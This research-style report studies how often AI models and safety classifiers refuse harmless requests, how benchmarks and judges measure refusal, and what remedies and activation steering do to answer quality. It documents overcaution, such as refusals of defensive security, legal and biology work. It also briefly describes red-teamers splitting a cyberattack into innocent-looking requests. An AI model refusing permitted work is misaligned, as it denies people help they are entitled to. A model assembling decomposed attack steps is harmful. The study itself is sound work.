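The anonymous June 2026 test described at the start is a useful case because its design is simple and its limits are easy to see. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects and sorted the subjects into three bands:

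| Band | Subjects | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to any guarded topic | High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| Harmless but close to one | High-school biology, college chemistry, college medicine | 32 of 45 |
| Expected to trigger the detector | Virology, computer security | 11 of 30 |
| All | | 43 of 120 |

Each question went to the model in a separate process, with the same instruction to reply using only a letter. A script recorded either an answer or an error message, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was a refusal. Because Opus 4.8 answered every question under the same conditions, faulty questions or a faulty script cannot explain the blocks.

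The bands are the best part of the design. The first shows whether the detector fires on everything, and the second shows whether it fires on ordinary schoolwork near a guarded topic. The headline rate of 36% includes a band that the tester expected the system to flag, but leaving that band out barely changes the rate, since 32 of 90 is also 36%.

Zero blocks in 45 questions is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6% on unrelated subjects. If the true rate were r, the chance of seeing no blocks would be (1 − r)⁴⁵, which equals 5% when r is 6.4%. (The Wilson interval, a common two-sided method that Weidener and colleagues use, puts the upper limit at about 8%.) As an approximation, zero events in n trials is compatible with a rate of up to 3/n. By that rule, a tester would need about 6,000 benign requests without a false alarm to support a claim that the rate is below 0.05%.

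By the same calculation, the true block rate for high-school biology, where all 15 questions were blocked, was probably at least 82%, which is a strong finding even from so few questions. The rate for computer security could have been as high as 18% even though none of its 15 questions were blocked, so the tester had little basis for suggesting that the cybersecurity detector might be far better calibrated than the biology one.

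The most surprising result, that the system blocked school biology more often than virology, is also uncertain because it depends on the four virology questions that got through. If the detector treated the two subjects alike, all four passes would still fall in the same subject about one time in ten. These calculations also assume that the questions were chosen at random, but the tester took the first 15 in each subject.

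The test covered a single configuration in June. Anthropic can retune the detector without changing the model, and did so in August, so the June rates no longer describe the product. The author is unknown, so readers cannot judge the work by a track record. The test measured how often the system blocked a question, not what the user lost as a result. The tester did not count how many of Opus 4.8's answers were correct. A pupil who got the Opus answer to the giraffe question may well have lost nothing.

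### Who decides that a request is benign

Every false-alarm rate depends on someone's judgement about which requests are harmless. A developer usually applies its own written rules. Anthropic, for example, classes virology as dual use, a category its biology classifier is supposed to catch. Blocking a virologist's legitimate question is therefore correct under those rules, but it is a false alarm if "harmless" means that a full answer would do no harm.

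Weidener and colleagues used public databases, rather than case-by-case judgement, to classify prompts. They wrote groups of three prompts that set the same protein-design task for different targets. A prompt counts as benign if its target is a human protein with no biosecurity warning, and as dual use if the target is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. Anyone can check these labels, but they describe the target and not the purpose of the request. For example, one dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and the benchmark counts a refusal as a success even though such a protein might be a step towards an antidote.

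Even a few wrong labels in a test set can greatly inflate a low false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags 0.05% of benign requests and 95% of dangerous ones. If 0.2% of the requests in a supposedly benign test set are really dangerous, the measured false-alarm rate will be about 0.24%, nearly five times the true one. A developer measuring a very accurate detector therefore has to read the flagged requests individually, which is practical because so few are flagged at such low rates.

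### Errors in counting refusals

When the model itself refuses, there may be no error message to count, so a person or program has to read the replies. The cheapest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Weidener and colleagues compared this method with a panel of three AI judges on 150 replies. The two methods agreed on 97.3% of the replies, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase search missed.

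Phrase matching can do much worse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) audited replies from three models, choosing cases where the phrase-matched label differed from the labels for most other models. Most of the sampled labels for one small model, OLMoE-1B-7B, were wrong. Published labels can also be wrong. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested an AI system for detecting failures in other models and examined four apparent mistakes by that system on harmless requests from a well-known benchmark. In three of them, the system was right and the benchmark had marked an explicit refusal as "no refusal".

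AI judges cope better with unusual wording. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told a judge to label what a reply does rather than what it claims to do, because a model may announce a refusal and then answer anyway. The judge matched the human labels on 95 of 100 replies. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families and got very similar measurements of over-refusal, which is reassuring, although both judges could make the same mistake.

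A judge that is more than 95% accurate can still be useless for measuring a rare event directly. Suppose an intervention makes a model refuse 0.5% of benign requests, and the model otherwise never refuses them. A judge that recognises 95% of refusals and mistakes 1% of ordinary answers for refusals will report a refusal rate of 1.47%, almost three times the true figure.

The paired design removes most of this error. The same judge would report a refusal rate of 1% for the answers produced with the intervention off, and subtracting that leaves 0.47%, which is close to the truth. This works only if the judge makes the same mistakes in both runs. Steering can make text clumsy, and a fallback model has its own style, either of which could change the judge's mistakes, so a tester should check the judge against human readers separately for each run.

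Error bars seldom include uncertainty about a benchmark's labels or the method of detecting refusals. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reports that a change to the training labels reduced refusals of harmless requests by 2.99 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 4.15, and notes that the interval leaves out both sources of uncertainty.

### Partial refusals

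Many replies fall between a full answer and a refusal. A model may explain the theory but omit the procedure, or answer an easier question than the user asked. *RefusalBench* reported an average refusal rate across 19 models of 20.0% on benign prompts under a strict definition, and 38.0% when answers with substantial omissions were also counted as refusals.

Neither figure measures the loss, because a partial answer may lack only a superfluous detail or the one number the user needed. Scoring usefulness on a scale, as in the paired design, measures the loss more directly but is harder for the judge. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of requests for help in evading unjust rules, checked an AI judge against two human reviewers. The judge agreed closely with them on whether a reply helped, deflected or refused. It was much less reliable on whether the reply engaged with the reasons for breaking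 the rule, and consistently gave models too much credit. A judge that overrated partial answers in the same way would understate the loss.

### Youden's J

Researchers often want a single number that rewards a model for refusing dangerous requests and penalises it for refusing harmless ones. A common choice is Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of benign requests refused

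A perfect model has a J of 1, and a model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often has a J of 0. J is therefore low for models that look safe only because they refuse nearly everything. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of the prompts in *RefusalBench*, the highest share of any model, but its J was 0.038.

The score depends heavily on which dangerous requests the tester uses. Weidener and colleagues calculated J once with their dual-use prompts and once with 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse:

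| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Clearly dangerous prompts refused | J, dual-use | J, clearly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.0% | 14.0% | 72.0% | 0.081 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |

Weidener and colleagues use the dual-use version for their main results, which puts Gemini eighth of 19 models. The project's public leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, uses the other version and puts Gemini third of 22. The leaderboard also replaced two of its three AI judges partway through, so scores for newer models such as Opus 4.8 are not strictly comparable with those for older models.

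J also gives both kinds of error the same weight, so Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.7 score almost the same in the last column of the table, though few developers would be indifferent between them. Out of 1,000 benign and 1,000 clearly dangerous prompts like those in the test, Opus 4.6 would refuse about 333 of the benign prompts and answer none of the dangerous ones, while MiniMax M2.7 would refuse 60 of the benign prompts and answer 280 of the dangerous ones.

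J also does not measure how much harm each false alarm does. A refusal that ends a long automated job counts the same as one a user gets around by rephrasing the question.

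## Refusals of harmless requests

When a model refuses a harmless request, how much the user loses depends partly on how the model refuses. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into three kinds. In a hard refusal, the model flatly declines. In a soft refusal, it deflects the request, for example by advising the user to consult a professional. In degraded assistance, it gives a general answer that leaves out the details the user would need to act on it.

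A user who gets a hard refusal loses the whole answer but knows it at once, and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A soft refusal may take longer to recognise, and the user may not recognise degraded assistance at all. For example, a novice administrator who asks which firewall rules will shut out an intruder and gets a general explanation of firewalls might not notice that the useful part is missing.

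A deflection can also hurt in itself. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and clinicians experience refusals in mental health conversations, counts a reply as a refusal if it steers the user to another topic when the context called for engagement. It also criticises the usual tests because they assess one message at a time, while people receive these replies during longer conversations.

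A refusal may be harder for an AI agent to work around than for a person, because the agent may be unable to rephrase the request or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent defending a network could fail silently and report the job as complete while the network remained exposed. This is a prediction, since their data came from people typing single requests.

### How the benchmarks work

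Most over-refusal benchmarks collect harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many a model refuses. They differ in where the requests come from and in what counts as a refusal.

Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts written by hand, and graders sort each reply into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. XSTest is now mainly of historical interest. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models in *Please refuse to answer me!*. Qwen3 8B refused 4.0% of the prompts and Llama 3 8B refused 5.2%, but Gemma 2 9B still refused 17.6%. Researchers also train models on XSTest prompts, so a low refusal rate may partly reflect that training.

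Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench by having a language model turn harmful material into harmless prompts that sound risky, then having other models check the results. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a subset of about 1,000 hard ones. It also has 600 harmful prompts, which are there to detect models that answer everything. The researchers tested 32 models from eight families.

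Most of OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts are not very provocative. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) finds that two models process the full set much like plainly harmless requests, and the hard subset more like harmful ones. Refusal rates depend heavily on which set is used. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3 8B refused about 11% of OR-Bench prompts. Qi and colleagues reported 67% for the same model, and their percentages are consistent with the hard subset. On those prompts, Gemma 2 refused 79% and Qwen3 31%.

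For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless prompts that models refuse. They extracted people, places, objects and ideas from harmful prompts. One model then wrote a harmless but alarming request about them, and a second model judged whether it was unsafe. They kept the request only if at least one model in a separate group refused it and a final check found it harmless. Otherwise, the first model tried again using the feedback. People reviewed the roughly 1,100 prompts in the test set.

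One set of models refused 40.5% of FalseReject prompts, compared with 12.1% of XSTest prompts and 6.2% of OR-Bench prompts. In a larger test of 29 models, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the FalseReject prompts. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%, and its score rose to 99.7% when Zhang and colleagues also gave credit for safe partial answers. Newer models have replaced all three.

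Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended XSTest to 340 safe prompts of 12 types and graded the replies by hand. Adding full and partial refusals gives these rates:

| Model (all now superseded) | Full refusals | Partial refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 12.8% | 8.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 23.4% | 4.0% | 27.4% |

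Yuan and colleagues also give 57.2% as the overall rate for Qwen2-VL, but this appears to be a mistake, because it matches the model's rate for role-play prompts alone. Some of the partial refusals are debatable too. One prompt asks for Harry Potter's social security number, and a model that said it didn't know would count as partly refusing, even though the number may not exist.

The same team wrote a second benchmark to test longer conversations. It has 30 scenarios, such as a game or a sociology class, each with 20 prompts that are safe within the scenario and often unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1 complied with more than 60% of the prompts on average, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70%. These rates probably overstate the problem, because the model receives the scenario only with the first prompt. After that, it receives each new prompt with up to four of its own recent replies. By the twentieth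 prompt, the input may no longer include the information that made the request safe, and an early refusal could make later ones more likely.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated 31,920 harmless health prompts for *Health-ORSC-Bench*, spanning seven categories, including self-harm and medical misinformation, and several levels of ambiguity. Of the 30 models they tested, the most safety-focused refused up to 80% of the hard prompts. Large models such as GPT-5 (since superseded) and Llama 4 refused more than some smaller ones, so greater ability did not by itself prevent needless refusals.

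### Who gets refused

Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests that students typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests were therefore for legitimate defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models are now old.

The models refused most often on the tasks where defenders most need help. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

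The models refused requests more often when they mentioned that the work was authorised (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%). When a request also contained an alarming word, the rate reached 50%. The mention may not have caused the refusals, because students may have brought up their role mainly when asking for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues then reworded refused requests to remove the mention, and the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they retried only refused requests, the rate could have fallen even if the new wording made no difference, because it could not have risen.

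Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They gave four small models that a court could run on its own computers 1,000 OR-Bench prompts on subjects that come up in criminal law, such as violence and illegal acts. Each model got every prompt both with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer", at a setting that removes random variation. Three of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, refused significantly more prompts after a legal opening. Qwen3 8B hardly ever refused and showed no significant change.

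Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite legal introduction than after an opening that told them to ignore their restrictions. The size of the effect varied by language. When the user claimed to work for a national supreme court, refusals by Apertus rose almost sixteenfold in French but less than twofold in German.

Kucherenko and colleagues asked language models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. In English, Llama's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0% when the prompt mentioned the supreme court. In French, Apertus's rose from 1.1% to 19.3%. Gemma and Qwen refused at most 0.5% in any language, whether or not the prompt mentioned the court, so a court could avoid most of this harm by choosing its model carefully.

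To explain why a statement of authority makes refusal more likely, Campbell and colleagues suggest that it may mark the request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often make them falsely. A model has good reason to give the claim little weight, since anyone can type it, but the claim is evidence of danger only if attackers make it more often than honest professionals do. Models can also trust such claims too much. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 accepts authorisation claims it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

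Over-refusal can also fall unevenly on the groups that a safety measure is supposed to protect. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models by asking them to rewrite hateful messages without the hate. The models refused between 3% and 32% of the time. They refused most often when the message attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology, so a moderator would get the least help with abuse of those groups. Refusal rates were lower in most of the other languages tested than in English, but they were still uneven across groups.

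### Do provocative prompts tell us about ordinary use?

These benchmarks consist of prompts chosen because they provoke refusals. For FalseReject, Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that some model had refused, so its 40% refusal rate partly reflects that selection. The figure is not evidence that models refuse anywhere near 40% of what ordinary people ask.

The benchmark rates matter, however, to people whose work often involves topics that safeguards cover, even though refusals of their requests barely affect the average over all traffic. If a model refused 40% of harmless requests that look dangerous, and these made up half of a criminal lawyer's requests, it would refuse a fifth of everything that lawyer asked. A developer therefore needs both the benchmark rate and an estimate of how often each group of users sends such requests.

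High refusal rates also occur on prompts that researchers didn't write to provoke refusals. The students in the cyber-defence competition were trying to protect their networks, and the Swiss judges were writing judgments. Without any legal opening, Llama 3.1 still refused 12.5% of the French court paragraphs and 25.6% of the German ones.

The court study also allows a small check of whether provocative prompts predict which models will refuse real work. In French, Llama refused the most OR-Bench prompts and the most court paragraphs of the four models, and Qwen refused the fewest of both. Gemma and Apertus, which ranked between them, were in opposite order on the two tests. Four models provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that a benchmark can at least identify a model that refuses far too much.

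### A cautious classifier around a permissive model

A company's over-refusal rate may cover only the model, even though the product people use has other safeguards too. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it ran those tests without the separate classifiers used in the product.

Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" by Fable 5 in tests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Vals AI, an independent testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The two findings are compatible because the tests covered different subjects, and Anthropic had put classifiers around the model to block biology and cybersecurity questions.

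Fable 5.1's classifiers block significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. Some of the remaining blocks follow from a rule that lets any user look for weaknesses in a program's source code but blocks the same search in a compiled program, the form that a computer runs. Attackers more often have only the compiled version, and Anthropic accepts that the rule will also stop some innocent searches.

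Gray Swan, an outside security firm, used an automated attacker to question Fable 5.1 on 100 dual-use topics and got useful information on only two. That is a strong result against an attacker, but professionals with a good reason to ask about the other 98 topics would presumably get no useful information either.

A new model can also become more cautious by itself. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

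OpenAI combines both approaches, using separate classifiers and training GPT-6 Astra to resist attempts to get forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of such attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures don't show how many harmless requests either model refuses. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI flags an honest security researcher by mistake, the error could affect every dual-use question they ask. Even published refusal rates for Claude, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 would be hard to compare directly, because companies generally choose their own test prompts.

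### Does reducing over-refusal make a model less safe?

Some comparisons suggest that a model can refuse dangerous requests reliably only if it also refuses many harmless ones. Of the models Yuan and colleagues tested, Qwen2-VL refused the most safe prompts and the most unsafe ones (about 91%), while DeepSeek-R1 refused the fewest safe prompts and only 81% of the unsafe ones.

A much larger comparison found no such pattern. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. A model's over-refusal rate had almost no correlation with how often it carried out harmful instructions (−0.10). Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, refused 33.5% of the harmless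 instructions, but other models were about as safe and refused far less often.

This shows that the two kinds of refusal can come apart, but not that a developer can reduce one in a given model without affecting the other. Three recent methods try to do that. (Steering can also reduce refusals, but it raises questions of its own.) All the results below are for small, older models:

| Method | Model | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful requests not handled safely |
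|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| Contrastive decoding (Qi and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 67.2% → 30.9% | 0.7% → 0.9% |
| Gradient correction (Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*) | Llama 2 7B Chat | 73.5% → 23.0% | 0.2% → 1.4% on one test, 4% → 4% on another |

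Contrastive training starts from the same model after ordinary safety training, while the other two methods start from the model as its developer released it.

**Contrastive training.** Lu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to models processing harmful requests and harmless lookalikes in similar ways. They add a stage before ordinary safety training that adjusts the model's earlier layers so that prompts from the same group produce more similar activations and prompts from different groups produce less similar ones. The pairs that the model distinguishes least well influence these adjustments most. The later layers stay fixed during this stage.

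Adding the lookalikes to ordinary safety training did much less, leaving Llama 3's refusal rate for the OR-Bench prompts at 41%. But the contrastive stage had drawbacks beyond the small loss of safety. When GPT-4o mini compared answers to ordinary instructions, it preferred the contrastively trained Llama 3 to the version with only ordinary safety training 46% of the time. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 56% to 51%. When Chen and colleagues later applied the same method to Llama 2 7B, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 46.8% to 44.1%. These losses matter because retraining changes the answer to every request, including the great majority that the model would never have refused.

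**Contrastive decoding.** Qi and colleagues leave the model's parameters alone and change how it chooses its first few tokens. They noticed that when a model refuses a harmless question, a helpful opening such as "Sure" is still among its candidates, with a low probability. Their method runs the model twice at each of these tokens, once normally and once with the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" The difference between the two runs shows which tokens go with refusing. The method then scores each candidate token:

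score = p + 4.5 × r, to encourage refusal

score = p − 4.5 × r, to discourage it

Here p is the token's probability under the instruction to refuse, and r measures how strongly that instruction favours the token. The method encourages refusal only if the model was already about to refuse. Its first choice of token must be the same with and without the instruction, and it must be at least 90% as confident without the instruction as with it. Otherwise, the method discourages refusal.

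This check seems to protect safety. SelfCD, an older method that discourages refusal on every request, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 failed to refuse from 0.7% to 8.5%. With the check, the share was 0.9%. On Gemma 2 and Qwen3, the new method slightly increased refusals of harmful requests while reducing refusals of harmless ones.

**Gradient correction.** Chen and colleagues ask why a model refuses harmless lookalikes even when its training data pair them with helpful answers. Each training example yields a gradient, which determines how the model's parameters change. Consider how strongly a model prefers refusing a certain lookalike to answering it. After one small training step on harmful requests, that preference changes by approximately:

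change = η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harmful

Here η is the size of the step, g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for refusing and answering the lookalike, and g_harmful is the combined gradient for refusing the harmful requests. The dot product measures how much two gradients point in the same direction. If g_harmful is more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse the lookalike. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B. They also found that the gradients for harmful requests closely resemble one another, possibly because refusals are repetitive, and so their effects add up.

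The remedy finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from the gradients for answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It also pushes the two groups of prompts apart, much as contrastive training does. According to the theory, the harmful gradients cause over-refusal, but the remedy leaves them unchanged because weakening them might make the model less safe. The theory therefore explains over-refusal better than it explains why the remedy works.

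The remedy helps, but less than it appears to in the table, because nearly four-fifths of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. As released, Llama 2 7B complied with 26.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples, 100 of which were lookalikes, raised compliance to 66.0%. Removing the shared directions raised it to 72.0%, and adding the contrastive part raised it to 77.0%.

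All three methods reduced safety only slightly, if at all, on these tests, and on Gemma 7B the gradient method improved it. But the tests consist largely of plainly harmful requests, which most models already refuse more than 90% of the time. A developer would also need to know whether an attacker could exploit the remedy by disguising a dangerous request as one of the harmless lookalikes the model has learned to answer. Even a small change can be large in relative terms. On one test, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response from Llama 2 rose about sevenfold, from 0.2% to 1.4%.

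### Safe completion

The remedies so far make a model more likely to answer. Safe completion instead changes the content of the answer, so that the model gives the safe part of the information and withholds the rest. *Health-ORSC-Bench* defines safe completion as giving the most helpful answer possible to a borderline question without including instructions that someone could use to do harm.

Each example answer in FalseReject's training data first distinguishes the safe and unsafe meanings of the question. It then answers the safe one in detail, explains any concern about the other, and ends with a reminder to be careful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that training on these answers substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without compromising safety. However, the warnings are at best unnecessary for a user whose question was harmless.

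Researchers disagree about whether a partial answer counts as a success. In their combined measure, Zhang, Xu and colleagues give partial answers full credit on both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that gave a cautious partial answer to everything would score 100%. Campbell and colleagues would count some of the same replies as degraded assistance and add them to the refusals. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary" and ask for finer distinctions.

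Partial answers can also carry a risk, because someone might assemble harmless pieces into something harmful. Anthropic hired a company called Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. In ten sessions, the company's testers split a cyberattack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered them. Four of those sessions ended with a working attack, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results alone. If so, Fable 5.1's answers added little danger, and refusing the requests would have hurt legitimate users more than attackers.

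## What steering does to an answer that was already fine

Steering usually still gives the user an answer, whereas a refusal withholds some or all of it. But the model writes the steered answer with altered activations, which may make it worse than it would have been without steering. Most steering research already includes the runs needed to measure the loss per false alarm, because researchers usually steer every input, including harmless ones. Their results indicate how much a false alarm would worsen an answer, provided that the requests they test resemble the ones a detector wrongly flags.

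### Finding a direction

A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, so it has a length and a direction.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers find a direction for refusal by applying the averaging method mentioned earlier to prompts the model should refuse and benign prompts, always using activations at the same token position:

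r = average(prompts to refuse) − average(benign prompts)

Because r is scaled to a length of 1, x · r measures how far an activation x extends along r. This value tends to be larger for prompts the model should refuse. But r includes every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts. If the prompts to refuse are also longer or more formal, r will partly represent length or formality, and steering along it will change those too.

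### Adding and removing

Researchers can add a multiple of the direction to the activation, with α setting the strength:

x′ = x + αr

Or they can remove whatever component the activation already has along it:

x′ = x − (x · r)r

Adding a vector along the trait direction r shifts every activation by the same amount, while removing the component along r does little where the trait is absent. Suppose a benign request produces an activation of length 10 that is perpendicular to r, so the trait is absent. Adding a vector of length 4 along r turns the activation by about 22 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 4/10). If an activation of the same length had a component of 0.1 along r, removing that component would turn it by about 0.6 degrees. If the component were 4, removing it would turn the activation by about 24 degrees.

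This favours removal when a detector fires by mistake, but removal can only suppress a trait, so a developer who wants the model to refuse more has to use addition instead.

Removal also depends on zero being a normal value for the component. If the component averages 3 on ordinary requests, setting it to zero disturbs all of them. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) says the resulting activation may be meaningless to the model, and reports that removal made a version of RWKV produce nonsense. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that addresses this by moving the component to its average on harmless examples instead of to zero.

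### Making Phi-3 Mini refuse more

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) provide an early, detailed measurement in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. To make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more dangerous requests, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of 32 "features" out of a possible 24,576. They looked for features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and chose the one that raised refusals most reliably. They then held that feature at a fixed value on every input.

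Steering that holds a feature at a fixed value changes the feature most on harmless requests. If the fixed value is 10, and the feature would otherwise be 6 for a dangerous request and 0 for a recipe request, steering adds 4 for the dangerous request and 10 for the recipe request.

| | No steering | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
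| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (exam questions) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The rise in refusals of safe prompts is unsurprising, since the feature promotes refusal, but the lower exam scores are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the exam answers, so the model was getting more questions wrong, even in mathematics. On MMLU it had also started to favour answer C.

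These figures give a rough estimate of the harm from each false alarm. If a detector wrongly triggered the milder setting on a school mathematics problem, the chance of a correct answer would fall by 12.5 percentage points. A refusal would reduce it by the full 82.5 points, so by this measure the milder setting does about 15% as much harm as a refusal, and the stronger setting about 57% as much.

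The researchers also amplified a feature linked to philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. Accuracy fell by as much or more, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering and not from refusal in particular. Steering a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B had similar effects, cutting MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%. (O'Brien and colleagues also report that Llama's refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 8% to 60.65%. That is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the GSM8K score and no whole number of XSTest's 250 safe prompts gives that percentage.)

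### Changes in behaviour that nobody targeted

Steering can have side effects other than wrong answers. Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models to stop refusing, invent fewer facts or show less social bias, and measured how much other behaviour changed.

Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring particular brands, worsened most, by up to 76%. Removing refusals reduced performance on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against invented facts shifted the models' political views by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left. These figures come from the worst of many combinations of method and model. On average, social behaviours and moral or political judgements changed by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models, counting improvements as well as losses. Reasoning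 scores changed by less than 2%.

The averages come from fairly gentle steering. Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. When they dropped this rule, the side effects often more than doubled. They also left out steering towards refusal, because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. If a false alarm triggered that kind of steering, it would be as bad for the user as an outright refusal.

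In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and steered each behaviour they could reliably control. Although they limited the steering strength to keep the text readable, steering one behaviour still shifted about 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The median shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas steering in random directions moved scores by only about 0.007.

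Many of these shifts would be minor for a user with a harmless question. One pattern, a tradeoff between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation, so the most common effect would be an answer that is too long or too short. But the shifts are hard to predict. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Measuring how similar the two directions are cannot predict this difference, because the similarity is the same whichever direction is steered. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a change spreads through later layers. In 68% to 78% of cases, their method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease.

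A successful result on the target behaviour can be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, compares models fresh from their initial training with fine-tuned models, which are trained further for particular uses. Steering against social stereotypes worked as intended on the models without fine-tuning, but on the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to stereotypes. The overall scores hid this difference. This is worrying for products because the chat models people use are fine-tuned. The suggested explanation is that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so steering along one direction affects several behaviours.

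### How damage grows with strength

A developer can always steer more gently. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, give a theoretical reason to expect weak steering to be a good bargain. At low strengths, they argue, the target behaviour changes in proportion to the strength, while the loss of helpfulness grows with its square. Leaving out two correction terms, their limit on the chance of a correct answer is:

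chance ≤ P / (P + (1 − P)(1 + k²s²/2))

P is the chance without steering, s is the strength, and k measures how sensitive the model is. If P is 80% and k is 0.5, the limit is 78% at a strength of 1, 73% at 2 and 57% at 4, so the loss grows from 2 points to 7 and then to 23. Wolf and colleagues found curves of this shape when they tested Llama 2 13B on exam questions and programming, and their fitted values of k for the exam questions were between 0.33 and 0.66. At a strength of 2.5, the model's behaviour had changed a great deal but its accuracy had fallen only moderately.

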